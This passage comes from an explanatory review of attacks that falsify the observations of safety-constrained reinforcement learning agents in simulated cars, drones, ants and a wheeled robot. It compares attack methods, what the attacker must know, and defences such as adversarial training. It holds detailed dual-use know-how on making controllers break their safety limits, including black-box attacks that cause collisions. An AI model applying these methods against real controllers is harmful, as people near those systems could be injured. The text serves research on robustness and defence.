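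By the strict definition, the maximum-cost attack was stealthy only in Car-Run, but in Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle it reduced reward by no more than 2 per cent, which would be hard to detect from a few runs. An attack can also be stealthy by accident, as MAD was in Drone-Run, where it raised the average reward from 346 to 351 and the cost from 0 to 48.

### Agents trained with other methods

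Liu and colleagues repeated some of the tests on Car-Run and Car-Circle with agents trained by three other methods. FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space), like PPO, learns only from recent runs of the current policy. SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO (Constrained Variational Policy Optimization) also reuse older experience. SAC-Lagrangian gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, whose size depends on a setting α. The table gives average costs, and for SAC-Lagrangian it shows the largest and smallest of the four values of α they tried.

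| Method | Task | No attack | MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | Car-Run | 0.00 | 0.95 | 27.00 | 25.10 |
| FOCOPS | Car-Circle | 0.00 | 19.94 | 31.25 | 48.88 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.1 | Car-Run | 0.32 | – | 167.77 | 158.71 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.1 | Car-Circle | 1.04 | – | 112.53 | 43.52 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.0001 | Car-Run | 0.00 | – | 41.89 | 15.16 |
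| SAC-Lagrangian, α = 0.0001 | Car-Circle | 5.23 | – | 84.21 | 52.97 |
| CVPO | Car-Run | 0.02 | 2.55 | 23.18 | 14.42 |
| CVPO | Car-Circle | 0.02 | 49.32 | 98.03 | 51.52 |

Both new attacks pushed every group of agents well over the limit, so the weakness is not specific to PPO-Lagrangian training. The SAC-Lagrangian agents with the smallest α already slightly exceeded the limit in Car-Circle before any attack.

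Which attack causes more cost depends on the training method. Against PPO-Lagrangian agents, the maximum-reward attack often caused more cost than the maximum-cost attack. Among the other agents, counting all four values of α, the maximum-cost attack caused more cost in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was FOCOPS in Car-Circle.

The quality of the critics might explain this. SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO train critics that evaluate actions as part of learning. PPO doesn't, so Liu and colleagues trained them separately for the attack. If the separate cost critics were less accurate than the reward critics, the maximum-cost attack would have been weakened more. They similarly suggest that the attacker should rely more on whichever critic is better, but they don't report how accurate the critics were.

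The maximum-reward attack was also no more reliably stealthy against these agents. It raised average reward for every group in Car-Run, but in Car-Circle it raised reward only for FOCOPS, from 304 to 383, and lowered it for CVPO and for SAC-Lagrangian at every value of α.

Encouraging random behaviour in training didn't protect the agents. The SAC-Lagrangian agents with the largest bonus for randomness, α, had the highest cost under the maximum-cost attack in both tasks. In theory, more randomness might help, because a small change in the observation shifts a more random policy's action probabilities less. But a larger bonus in training may not make the finished policy much more random, so this result doesn't test the theory directly.

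In Car-Run, the agents' speed before the attack seems to have mattered more. The two fastest groups, PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian with the largest α, earned 561 and 545 without an attack and had costs of 184 and 168 under the maximum-cost attack. No other group earned more than 530 or had a cost above 91. The slower agents may have kept a margin below the speed limit, which would explain the difference, but comparing seven groups trained in different ways can't establish the cause.

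### Mixing the two attacks

The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks can share a single search that maximises a weighted sum of the two critics:

w × Q_c + (1 − w) × Q_r.

A weight w of 1 on cost gives the maximum-cost attack, and a weight of 0 gives the maximum-reward attack. Liu and colleagues reported detailed results for weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and found that no weight was best overall.

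In Car-Run, the cost was about 184 at every weight. Each attack on its own also reached 184, so mixing them could not raise the cost further, and the results can't be used to choose the best weight. In Car-Circle, the cost went from 85 to 78 to 75 as the weight on cost fell, but these differences are too small to support a trend because the standard deviations were between 36 and 41.

All three Car-Circle mixtures had costs closer to the maximum-reward attack's 89 than to the maximum-cost attack's 39. Their rewards, however, were between 242 and 253, close to the maximum-cost attack's 248 and well below the maximum-reward attack's 296. A difference in scale between the two critics might explain the costs, but it doesn't fit the rewards. A run in Car-Circle earns a reward of several hundred and normally has a cost of about 1, so the reward critic could dominate the sum even when its weight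 is only 0.25. A fairer test would first put the two critics on the same scale.

### A later test on teams of agents

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with teams of safe agents, using the earlier attacks as baselines for their own. In their robot-hand task, six agents control the hand together, and the attacker deceives one, two or three of them, with ε set to 0.06. There are 12 comparisons, one for each combination of four training methods and three numbers of deceived agents.

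The maximum-cost attack caused more cost than both random noise and MAD in 9 of the 12 comparisons, while the maximum-reward attack did so in only 5. But the maximum-reward attack was stealthier, leaving the team's average reward above its normal level in all 12 comparisons, while the maximum-cost attack did so in 8. An attacker in this task would therefore have to choose between more harm and better concealment, whereas in Ant-Circle the maximum-reward attack was better at both.

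The results also depend strongly on how the team was trained. Teams trained with MAPPO-Lag, a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian, had zero cost without an attack. Their cost stayed at zero under random noise and MAD, even when the attacker deceived three agents, but the maximum-cost attack raised it to 18.6. Teams trained with MACPO had a cost of 66 without an attack. Random noise raised it to between 96 and 129, more than the maximum-reward attack did with the same number of deceived agents. With three deceived agents, random noise also raised it more than the maximum-cost attack did.

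### When total cost falls as an attack gets worse

All these comparisons use the total cost of a run. A more harmful attack can lower that total if it ends runs early, for example by crashing the robot.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* shows this in Drone-Circle, using an attack that needs no access to the agent's network. The paper tests one of the agents that Liu and colleagues had released, in runs of up to 300 steps. As ε grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of runs that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent.

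The total cost rose from 27.18 at ε = 0.01 to 54.82 at ε = 0.05, then fell to 43.2 at ε = 0.10. The cost per step was still rising at ε = 0.10, so the lower total does not mean that the attack had become weaker.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much shorter the runs became. At ε = 0.05, a total cost of 54.82 over at most 300 steps means a cost of at least 0.183 per step. The cost per step was no lower at ε = 0.10, so a total of 43.2 there implies an average run of at most 236 steps, at least a fifth below the 300-step maximum.

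Reporting the cost per step and the share of episodes that end early alongside the total avoids the problem. Another solution is to count the missing steps as violations, as the same researchers did in tests with a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They divided each drive into 300-step segments and counted both the steps with a violation and the steps left undriven after the robot went off the track. Without an attack, these made up 9 per cent of the steps.

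On that measure, a version of MAD beat a version of the maximum-cost attack. With access to the agent's network and ε at 0.1, MAD drove the robot off the track in all 5 segments, for an average cost of 84 per cent. The maximum-cost version did so in 3 of 10 segments, for an average of 22.5 per cent. The cost critic's prediction hardly changed within the allowed perturbations, and following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle. However, the comparison put the maximum-cost attack at a disadvantage, because the original attack uses a critic for actions and this agent had only a critic for states.

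### Could early endings explain Drone-Circle?

Runs ending early might also explain why MAD caused more total cost than the two new attacks in Liu and colleagues' Drone-Circle tests. This is an inference, since they report total reward and cost but not the length of the runs.

The drone's total reward and total cost were both lower under the new attacks than under MAD. Reward was 265 under MAD, 153 under the maximum-cost attack and 122 under the maximum-reward attack, and the costs were 42, 24 and 20. Both totals grow with the length of a run, so a drone that crashes early has less time to accumulate either. Cost divided by reward was about 0.16 for all three attacks. If the drone earned reward at the same rate under each attack while flying, then it also violated the safety rule at nearly the same rate, and MAD caused more total cost only because the drone flew for longer.

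That assumption may be wrong, because an attack can also reduce reward by pushing the drone away from the circle without ending the run. If every run lasted the full 300 steps, MAD caused violations on 14 per cent of steps and the new attacks on 7 to 8 per cent, which would make MAD more harmful.

The perturbation size is another reason for caution. Liu and colleagues used an ε of 0.025 for the drone. In the later experiments, total cost was still rising between 0.02 and 0.05 and fell only at larger values. Those experiments used a different attack on a single trained agent. An attack that follows a critic might crash the drone at a smaller ε, but the experiments don't show that it does.

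Chance could also explain part of the gap. The standard deviation of the cost was 37 under MAD and 30 under the maximum-cost attack, and there were only five trained agents. If most of that variation was between agents rather than between runs, the averages are uncertain by about 17 and 14, compared with a gap of 18. Because both attacks were tested on the same five agents, comparing their results on each agent would be more informative than comparing the averages.

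Even if early endings explain the anomaly, the maximum-cost attack still fails to maximize cost. An exact version would keep the drone flying outside the safe strip for as long as possible, because no more cost accrues after a crash. The practical version doesn't plan ahead, so it doesn't account for its own later interference, which brings the drone down.

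## What must an attacker know, and when does it need to act?

The maximum-cost attack searches through the agent's own network, guided by a critic that predicts the agent's future cost, and an outsider may have access to neither. Later attacks use other sources of information about safety, such as the written safety rule, recordings of the agent at work, or demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants. In all of them, the attacker still has to read the agent's true observation and replace it with a false one.

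| Attack | Needs the agent's network? | What points it towards a violation | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | Nothing | – |
| MAD | Yes | Nothing | – |
| Maximum cost, maximum reward | Yes | A cost or reward critic | – |
| Reversed safety rule | Not in every version | The written rule | The task's dynamics or a simulator |
| Inferred safety rule | Not in every version | A rule fitted to recorded runs | The task's dynamics or a simulator |
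| Recovered constraint | No | 20 recordings of safe runs | A simulator with the task's reward |
| Imitated behaviour | No | Demonstrations of the target behaviour | Trials on the agent itself |

An attacker can get the critics more easily than it might seem from the table. Liu and colleagues had to train their own critics for PPO agents, and an attacker who can watch an agent and see when it incurs cost could do the same. Jiang and colleagues needed even less, because they trained a critic alongside their own agent and used it to attack agents whose networks they treated as unknown.

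### A safety rule that gives a distance

In most of these experiments, the cost at each step is either 0 or 1. Under a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, a car's cost is 0 at both 1.2 and 1.49 metres per second, and 1 at 1.51. Below the limit, the cost therefore doesn't show how close the car is to breaking it.

The robustness value from signal temporal logic provides that hint because it works as a signed distance to a violation. For the rule "always stay below 1.5 metres per second", the value at each moment is 1.5 minus the speed, so it is 0.3 at 1.2 metres per second and −0.1 at 1.6. The value for a whole drive is the lowest of these.

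An attacker can use the robustness to measure its progress even while the cost stays at 0. For example, a false observation that makes the car speed up from 1.2 to 1.3 lowers the robustness from 0.3 to 0.2.

### Reversing the written rule

Negating a rule changes the sign of its robustness. For example, the negation of "always keep the speed below 1.5" is "at some point reach 1.5", and its robustness is the highest speed minus 1.5. An attacker who knows the safety rule can therefore use the robustness of its negation as the objective to maximize.

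The attack of Jiang and colleagues has two stages when the attacker has full knowledge of the agent and the task. The attacker first uses the task's dynamics to find the action that would give the safety rule its lowest robustness one step later. It then searches the perturbation set for the false observation that brings the agent's action closest to that one, excluding observations that would make the agent seem to lose progress towards its goal.

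If the attacker doesn't know the dynamics, it trains a second agent, rewarded for satisfying the reversed rule, and uses that agent's actions as targets. If it doesn't know the policy, it trains a substitute on the same task and searches through the substitute's network. The black-box version does both, but its attacker knows more than the name suggests, since it still has the complete rule, including the goal, and can practise in the environment. Jiang and colleagues say that training a substitute becomes impractical if the reward function is unknown.

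The table shows the percentage of runs in which each version broke the safety rule at the largest perturbation size tested, 0.15. The agents had learned from temporal-logic rules. The first column of results gives the best of three older attacks: one that follows a reward critic, one that learns to lower reward, and MAD. All three ran without access to the agent's network. In DC Motor, a motor has to turn to a set angle, and in Bicycle, a vehicle has to reach a set speed and steering angle.

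| Task | Best older attack | Black box | Dynamics known | Policy known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 11.4 | 38.6 | 52.0 | 62.4 | 74.6 |
| CarCircle | 16.8 | 19.2 | 26.8 | 32.6 | 90.4 |
| DC Motor | 21.2 | 22.4 | 24.4 | 41.2 | 46.0 |
| Bicycle | 23.0 | 28.8 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 46.2 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns, where the reversed rule helps a great deal in PointGoal and somewhat in Bicycle. In CarCircle and DC Motor the gains are 2.4 and 1.2 points, which could easily be chance with 500 runs per figure. Jiang and colleagues stress the contrast in CarCircle between 90.4 per cent and less than 17, but the attack with 90.4 per cent has a better objective and also knows much more, so the contrast doesn't separate the two effects.

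The CarCircle results also show that the two kinds of knowledge depend on each other. Knowing the dynamics alone raises the rate by about 8 points and knowing the policy alone by about 13, but knowing both raises it by 71. Knowing the dynamics helps the attacker choose a good target action, and knowing the policy helps it make the agent take that action, so either is of little use without the other.

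A second set of tests is less favourable to the written rule. Jiang and colleagues attacked agents that had a separate cost signal, using four training methods, two tasks and four perturbation sizes. In 31 of the 32 comparisons, the maximum-cost attack with a substitute critic made agents break the rule more often than their black-box attack did. Against PPO-Lagrangian agents in CarCircle at the largest perturbation size, the violation rates were 54.3 per cent for the maximum-cost attack and 22.0 per cent for the black-box attack. The maximum-reward attack also outperformed the black-box attack in 24 of the 32 comparisons.

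One likely reason is that the two-stage search, like the attack of Zhu and colleagues, can target an action that the attacker can't make the agent take. Whatever the reason, an outside attacker did better with a learned prediction of cost than with the exact rule.

### Inferring the rule from recorded runs

An attacker may not have the written rule. Fan, Jiang and colleagues infer it from 100 recorded episodes per task, or about 100,000 steps, in *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining* (2026).

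The attacker writes the form of the rule by hand and leaves the numbers blank, as in "always stay below d". An algorithm then fits d to recorded runs, loosening it if any run breaks the rule and tightening it if every run satisfies the rule by a margin. It stops when the run closest to breaking the rule only just complies.

The inferred constraints were close to the true ones. In PointCircle, where the agent circles between two walls at −1 and 1 metre, the inferred walls were at −1.009 and 1.009 metres. In a swimming task with a speed limit of 0.2282 metres per second, the inferred limit was 0.2265.

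But the method finds the limits of the agent's behaviour, which may differ from the limits the rule sets. If a car never exceeds 1.2 under a limit of 1.5, the attacker will infer a limit of about 1.2. An attack that then pushes the car to 1.3 breaks the inferred limit but does no harm, because the car stays within the real one. The method therefore works best on agents that run close to their limits, where reward also tends to be highest.

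In the attack by Fan and colleagues, the attacker must know which quantities the safety constraint concerns, but not its numerical values. Each recording also includes the cost at every step, which the attacker uses to discard unsafe runs. The paper's description of the attack as needing no prior knowledge of the constraint is therefore true only of the numerical values.

The robustness value can also be misleading when a rule mixes units. The swimming rule limits forward speed in metres per second and sideways position in metres, and its robustness is the smaller of the two margins. At 0.2 metres per second the speed margin is about 0.03, so position affects the robustness only when the agent is within about 3 centimetres of the position limit. An attacker trying to lower this robustness will therefore target speed almost entirely.

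### Does the false observation move the robot?

An observation attack must leave the true state alone. In the equations that define their attack problem, Fan and colleagues break this condition. They write the next state as

s′ₜ₊₁ = f(s′ₜ, a′ₜ),

where f is the task's dynamics, s′ₜ is the false observation and a′ₜ is the action the agent takes in response. The false observation appears as the starting point of the movement. If a car is 50 centimetres from a wall and the attacker reports 40, this equation moves the car 10 centimetres closer before it has done anything.

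The error can reverse the attack's effect. Reporting a nearer wall counts as dangerous in the equation, but a sensible policy will steer away from a wall that appears nearer, so an attacker who solved the problem as written might make the car safer.

Their proofs use the correct form, f(sₜ, a′ₜ), in which only the action changes. Their attack algorithm, like that of Jiang and colleagues, first picks a target action and then uses the false observation only to bring the agent's action closer to that target. If the attacker calculates the target from the true state, the algorithm also avoids the mistake, which then affects only the problem statement.

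In the same passage, Fan and colleagues make another weak argument, that an attack that looks one step ahead can remain effective over many steps because the future depends only on the current state. This premise implies that an attacker can ignore the past, but the attacker still has to consider the future, as in the example of the car that had to drift to the edge before it could reach the ditch.

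### An accurate rule without the network

When the attacker had full knowledge, this attack made the agent break the safety rule in more than 90 per cent of runs in PointCircle and the swimming task at the largest perturbations. In PointGoal, the share of safe runs fell from an already low 41 per cent to 10 per cent.

Fan and colleagues tested versions of the attack with different levels of knowledge and scored each by its cost per unit of perturbation. At the largest perturbation size in PointCircle, the attack scored 0.57 with full knowledge and 0.50 with knowledge of the policy alone. With knowledge of the dynamics alone, or of neither, it scored 0.01, the same as random noise. The absolute scores don't match the stated definition, since an average cost above 400 at a size of 0.20 would give a score above 2,000, not the reported 0.57. The scores should still rank the attacks within one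 task and one perturbation size.

The attacker in this task knew where the walls were to within a centimetre. Without the agent's network, that knowledge achieved almost nothing.

Poor substitutes may explain some of the failure in the other tasks. The swimmer's substitute had an average cost of 162, compared with less than 4 for the swimmer itself, so the two almost certainly behaved differently. In PointGoal, the agent trained to break the rule had a cost of only 15 in 1,000 steps, compared with 9 for the victim before any attack, so making the victim copy its actions would have added little cost.

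### Recovering a constraint from twenty safe runs

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* removes most of the remaining assumptions. The attacker has 20 recordings of safe runs without cost labels and a simulator that gives the task's reward. It never sees the agent's network or critics, and it doesn't test false observations on the agent beforehand.

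The method rests on a simple idea. A learner that chases reward will go to places that a safe expert avoids, so the difference between them hints at what the rule forbids. The attacker builds three models:

1. A constraint network learns to give −1 to states from the recordings and +1 to states that the attacker's own learner visits.
2. The learner trains again, now with a penalty for states that score high. Its final policy stands in for the victim's.
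3. A dynamics network learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and an action.

During the attack, the attacker feeds a false observation to the stand-in policy, uses the dynamics model to predict where the resulting action would lead from the true observation, and scores that prediction with the constraint network. It then adjusts the false observation to raise the score. Because the prediction starts from the true observation, the false one can affect it only through the agent's choice of action.

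In terms of tempting policies, the constraint network is used to identify extra reward that the expert does not collect. It can be wrong because an unskilled learner also visits states that the expert avoids for reasons unrelated to safety. The researchers acknowledge that distinguishing two policies is a different task from identifying violations.

The attack was tested on four Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and one driving map, at three perturbation sizes each. It caused more cost than every random attack in 12 of these 15 conditions. In 7 of those 12, it also caused more cost than both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, which had access to the victim's own critics. In the other three conditions, all in the Car-Run and Drone-Run tasks, it caused less cost than random noise.

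Under attack, the average cost of a 300-step run in Car-Run rose from 0.1 to 257. On the driving map, the cost reached only 12 in a run of up to 1,001 steps, so the car was speeding for a small part of the drive, and reward fell by 4 per cent. The paper also cites Drone-Run as a case where the danger doesn't show in the reward, because reward under attack rose from 829 to 964 as the perturbations grew. But the same agent's reward was 1,137 without an attack, so an operator would have seen a fall of 15 to 27 per cent.

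The recordings can come from a different agent doing the same task. In a larger test, covering 33 combinations of agents and perturbation sizes, the median cost with another agent's recordings was 1.03 times that with the victim's own. The attack beat random noise in 25 combinations with another agent's recordings and in 19 with the victim's own, a lower rate than the 12 out of 15 in the smaller test.

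Another agent's recordings can work better than the target's own. In Car-Run, violations were so rare that the attacker could not recover a working constraint from some agents' own runs. Swapping the recordings of two agents raised the cost from 4.9 to 102 for one and from 0 to 130 for the other.

### The robot and the flat critic

The same researchers attacked the small wheeled robot on its indoor track. They altered the encoded camera image and speed readings inside the robot's software and did not try to change what the camera captured.

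Their attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs. Two versions of MAD with the same limited access did so in 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 runs. The maximum-cost attack, which used the robot's own cost critic, succeeded in 3 of 10. The robot never left the track in 5 runs with random noise or in 20 runs without an attack.

Surprisingly, an attack with inside information did worse than one built from recordings. The researchers attribute this to the nearly flat critic. A gradient search follows the slope of the predicted cost, and where that cost hardly changes, the remaining slope may reflect little more than small errors in the critic.

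This explanation is plausible because a well-behaved agent seldom incurs cost, so its critic is trained on few examples of what leads to a violation. The robustness value avoids this problem because it changes with every small change in speed. The recovered constraint also has a slope, since the network's output must go from −1 to +1 somewhere between the expert's states and the learner's. But the paper doesn't measure the critic's slope, and the design of the robot's task suggests another explanation.

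In training, the robot's cost counted only excessive speed, and leaving the track was a penalty in the reward. Fast turns and the steps left undriven after an exit were added only in the final scoring. Even a perfect cost critic would therefore have given an attacker little reason to steer the robot off the track, which is what the exit counts measure. The recorded runs presumably stayed on the track, so the constraint recovered from them could treat anything off the track as forbidden. The attack from recordings may have done better partly because its constraint was more relevant to the outcome being measured.

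### Is the signal worth more than the network?

These results suggest that an attacker gains more from a usable signal of where violations occur than from access to the agent. The demonstration-based study allows a rough test of this in simulation, because it also ran its attack through the victim's real network and repeated it with a meaningless constraint trained on shuffled labels. The table combines those results with the main ones, all at a perturbation size of 0.10.

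| Task | Random noise | Victim's network, meaningless constraint | Stand-in network, recovered constraint | Victim's network, recovered constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 39.1 | 52.8 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| Car-Run | 34.0 | 49.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 11.7 | 14.9 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| Drone-Run | 128.8 | 83.9 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

In the first three tasks, an attacker with a good constraint but no access to the agent's network did more harm than one with full access that didn't know where the danger was. In Car-Circle, access to the real network added almost no harm. Drone-Run was the exception, as a good constraint or network access alone did less harm than noise, while the two together did twice as much harm as noise. The columns come from separate evaluations of 20 and 50 runs, so small differences mean little.

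Replacing the meaningless recovered constraint with a measure of how far a state lies from the recordings weakened the attack in 9 of 12 conditions. The constraint therefore did more than mark unusual states as unsafe. The learner's reward-seeking runs had added information about which unusual states to aim for.

The robot experiment suggests the opposite. When the attacks used the robot's real network, the demonstration-based attack caused an exit in every run, but so did MAD, which does not take safety into account. On a narrow track, almost any large steering error causes an exit. The safety signal mattered once the attacks no longer had access to that network. MAD's cost, as a share of each run, then fell from 84 to 35 per cent, while that of the demonstration-based attack fell from 82 to 65 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

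PointCircle belongs in the same group, because an accurate rule was useless there without the network. So the signal helps most when many wrong actions are harmless and the attacker has a decent approximation of the agent, but access alone is enough when most mistakes are dangerous.

Keeping an agent's network secret is therefore weak protection. The recordings that laboratories publish to help others train safe agents can be enough to attack such an agent, even one that was not used to produce them.

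### Choosing the behaviour instead of the violation

An attacker can also demonstrate the result it wants instead of using the safety rule. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who makes a self-driving car slow down at a chosen crossing to cause congestion, or drive to a particular shop.

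The attacker in Yamabe and colleagues' method records itself performing the target behaviour a few times. A second network, the discriminator, then learns to distinguish these demonstrations from the attacked agent's behaviour, and the attacker earns reward for false observations that make the two hard to tell apart. As in SA-RL, the agent is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker needs no gradients from it. In the strictest version, the attacker sees only the states that follow the agent's actions, not the actions themselves. Yamabe and colleagues report that this version is competitive with attacks that have full access.

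The drawback is that the attacker has to feed false observations to the real agent many times to train the attack. The attack from 20 recordings avoids this.

Yamabe and colleagues tested only standard agents. Against a safe agent, an attacker could demonstrate a tempting policy, such as driving above the speed limit, and would need neither a critic nor a rule. Success would still depend on which actions the attacker can make the agent take. Their crossing example raises a different problem for safe training, because a car that stops where an attacker wants it to may cause harm on the road and still have a cost of zero.

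### Choosing the moment

The attack with the inferred rule keeps the last 20 robustness values and interferes only when the current one is at or below their 10th percentile. Adaptive MAD, an earlier attack, acted only in states with a high predicted cost, although Fan and colleagues write that all earlier attacks on safe agents act at every step.

The attack's threshold is relative to the recent past, so the attack can start too early or miss opportunities. When a car pulls away from a standstill, its margin below the speed limit shrinks at each step, so the attack switches on while the car is still slow. When a car cruises just below the limit and its speed varies slightly, the attack switches on only when the margin is smallest, although every step is an opportunity.

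The experiments don't show how much waiting helps. Fan and colleagues never run the same attack at every step for comparison, and their efficiency score divides by the size of the perturbations, not their number.

An attacker that waits until the distance to violation is small may also act too late. At 13 metres per second, a car that can brake at 7.6 metres per second squared needs about 11 metres to stop. If the attacker can keep it from braking until less than that distance remains, the collision becomes certain while a robustness value based on distance is still about 11 metres.

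An attacker that plans can use such moments. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) train one on a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. The car has the same braking limit as in the example above and a top speed of 15 metres per second. The attacker earns a reward of 1 for a collision and nothing otherwise. At each step it chooses a target acceleration for the car, then uses the car's network to find a false observation that brings the car's acceleration close to that target.

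Their safe agent, trained with SAC-Lagrangian, had no collisions in ordinary tests. Under attack it collided in 1.4 per cent of runs at a perturbation size of 0.01, 83 per cent at 0.03 and 92 per cent at 0.05. An agent trained with the same algorithm but without the constraint collided in 65 per cent of runs at 0.03, so safe training gave no protection at that size. The safe car's average speed rose slightly, from 13.1 to 13.6 metres per second, a change unlikely to alarm an operator.

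In a run that they examined closely, the collisions came between steps 15 and 20, after a series of shifts that had no immediate effect, as one would expect if small errors add up. But they don't compare collision rates with those of an attacker that looks only one step ahead, so they don't measure the value of planning either.

Yamabe and colleagues study timing theoretically, deriving an upper limit on how closely an attacker can bring the agent to a target behaviour. In this limit, the agent's sensitivity to false observations counts most at the start of a run. A wrong action changes every state that follows, so an early one affects more of the run. How much an early attack matters for a safe agent depends on whether the agent can recover. A car nudged sideways at the start of a long straight road will be back in its lane within seconds, and the attacker will have to begin again. If the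 same nudge puts the car on the wrong side of a barrier, the attacker may not need to act again.

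## Does training against these attacks make an agent safe?

An agent can learn to cope with false observations if it meets them during training. Liu and colleagues attack the agent throughout its training and apply the cost limit to the attacked runs. The ideal they aim for is to

maximise V_r(π∘ν) subject to V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ, for every attacker ν.

Nobody can train against every attacker, so they use either the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward attack. Each round of this adversarial training has four steps:

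1. The agent acts while the attacker falsifies its observations.
2. The usual PPO-Lagrangian update adjusts the policy and the multiplier λ, treating the attacked runs as ordinary ones.
3. The reward and cost critics learn from the same runs, and the attacker switches to the new critics and the new policy.
4. The perturbation size ε grows by a fixed amount until it reaches its final value.

The training update works unchanged because the attacked policy is still an ordinary policy for the same task. The perturbation limit ε starts small because a strong attack early in training could keep the agent from exploring and leave it too cautious.

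In effect, the agent learns to keep a margin. The earlier car, for example, ends up 5 centimetres outside its lane because an attacker adds 25 centimetres to every reading. Its cost is high, so λ rises until the car learns to hold a reading of, say, 30 centimetres instead of 20. The attacked car is then 5 centimetres inside the lane. Without an attack, it stays 30 centimetres from the edge, which is safe but may earn less reward.

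Sometimes no margin is enough. If the attacker can make a car near the left edge and a car near the right edge receive the same observation, a policy that responds only to the current observation must steer both the same way.

### What the guarantee covers

If training produces an agent whose expected cost is within the limit under the exact maximum-cost attack, the agent is also within the limit under every other attack of that size, because by definition none of them causes more cost. This includes sensor noise of the same size and no attack at all, since the true observation is always in the perturbation set. The guarantee doesn't cover larger perturbations, and training may not find such an agent.

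The maximum-reward attack gives a weaker guarantee. If the agent stays within the limit under this attack, its attacked policy is feasible and so earns no more reward than the best feasible policy. The agent earns at most as much under any other attack of the same size, so none of these attacks can make it follow a tempting policy.

A trained agent can still be made to behave unsafely in other ways. Suppose the car in the four-action task has learned to drive slowly, and false observations can make it brake or swerve but never drive fast. The maximum-reward attack does not change the observation, because driving slowly earns more reward than braking or swerving, so the cost stays at 0. An attacker who makes the car swerve raises the cost to 40.

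Neither guarantee carries over fully to the attacks that Liu and colleagues trained against, because their critics leave out the attacker's later interference. In their experiments, agents trained against the maximum-cost attack stayed within the limit of 5 under that attack in all six tasks, but exceeded it under the maximum-reward attack in five. In Car-Circle, the average cost was 1.44 under the maximum-cost attack and 8.99 under the maximum-reward attack. Discounting can't explain the difference, because 8.99 would still discount to about 2, which is more than 1.44, even if every violation came at the end of the 300-step run.

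### Penalising changes of action

The standard alternative, which Zhang and colleagues introduced for agents trained on reward alone, leaves the training runs unattacked. After each run, an attacker computes a false observation s̃ for every recorded state s. The training objective then includes the penalty

β × D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s̃)),

where β sets its weight. The agent's response to the true observation serves as a fixed target, and training moves only its response to the false one. MAD normally chooses s̃.

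The theorem that justifies the penalty limits the loss of reward to a constant times the change in the action distribution. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant to 2/(1−γ)² times the largest reward in a single step. With γ at 0.99, this raises it from about 19,800 to 20,000 times that reward, so the correction matters little in practice. More usefully, the paper replaces the largest change in any state with the average change over the states the agent visits, which is what the penalty reduces. It also shows that the same term appears in bounds for two other robust training methods, which helps explain why adding the penalty improves both.

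For cost, the constant is 80,000 when γ is 0.995 and the largest cost per step is 1. The average total variation distance would have to be below about 0.00006 to guarantee that cost rises by no more than 5.

In practice, the penalty leaves larger changes in action than that. These changes may reduce a standard agent's reward only slightly, but if a car is travelling just below a speed limit, a little extra throttle is enough to put it over the limit at every step. Like the MAD attack, the penalty doesn't account for whether a change in action is dangerous.

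Liu and colleagues tried replacing MAD with their own attacks in the penalty. Agents trained with the maximum-cost attack did well in Car-Run. They earned a reward of 552 without an attack, compared with 561 for undefended agents, and their average cost stayed below 3.3 under every attack tested. Elsewhere, training often collapsed. With the maximum-reward attack, for example, reward fell from 346 to 0.3 in Drone-Run and from 187 to 0.6 in Ant-Circle.

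They attribute the collapse to the penalty pulling the agent towards less rewarding behaviour. The maximum-reward attack looks for observations to which the agent responds with high-reward behaviour, and the penalty makes that response more like what the agent does at the true, less rewarding observation.

For example, suppose a car opens the throttle at a speed reading of 1.2 metres per second and eases off at 1.3. When the true speed is 1.3, the attack lowers the reading to 1.25 to make the car accelerate more. The penalty then teaches the car to ease off at 1.25. Later, when the true speed is 1.25, the attack lowers the reading to 1.2, and the car learns to ease off there as well. After enough rounds, it hardly moves. MAD does not favour rewarding observations, so training against it need not always push behaviour in the same direction. The maximum-cost attack can cause the same problem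 where high cost and high reward go together, and in Ant-Circle it also reduced reward to almost nothing.

### Safety gained and reward lost

Liu and colleagues tested the defended agents with the same five attacks they had run on undefended agents in all six tasks. Each cell below shows the average reward without an attack, followed by the highest average cost under any of the five attacks.

| Task | No defence | Penalty with MAD | Trained against maximum cost | Trained against maximum reward |
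|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184.1 | 534 / 13.8 | 506 / 0.0 | 498 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79.0 | 339 / 56.9 | 263 / 13.5 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 120.7 | 700 / 122.7 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89.2 | 436 / 126.3 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 42.0 | 600 / 72.8 | 310 / 11.2 | 358 / 12.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 80.6 | 198 / 82.2 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

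Adversarial training greatly reduced the harm in every task. Training with the standard penalty preserved most of the reward but protected the agents only in Car-Run, where the cost still exceeded the limit. Under the maximum-cost attack in Car-Circle, penalty-trained agents incurred a cost of 126.3, more than three times the 38.6 for undefended agents. Agents trained against that attack incurred a cost of 1.44.

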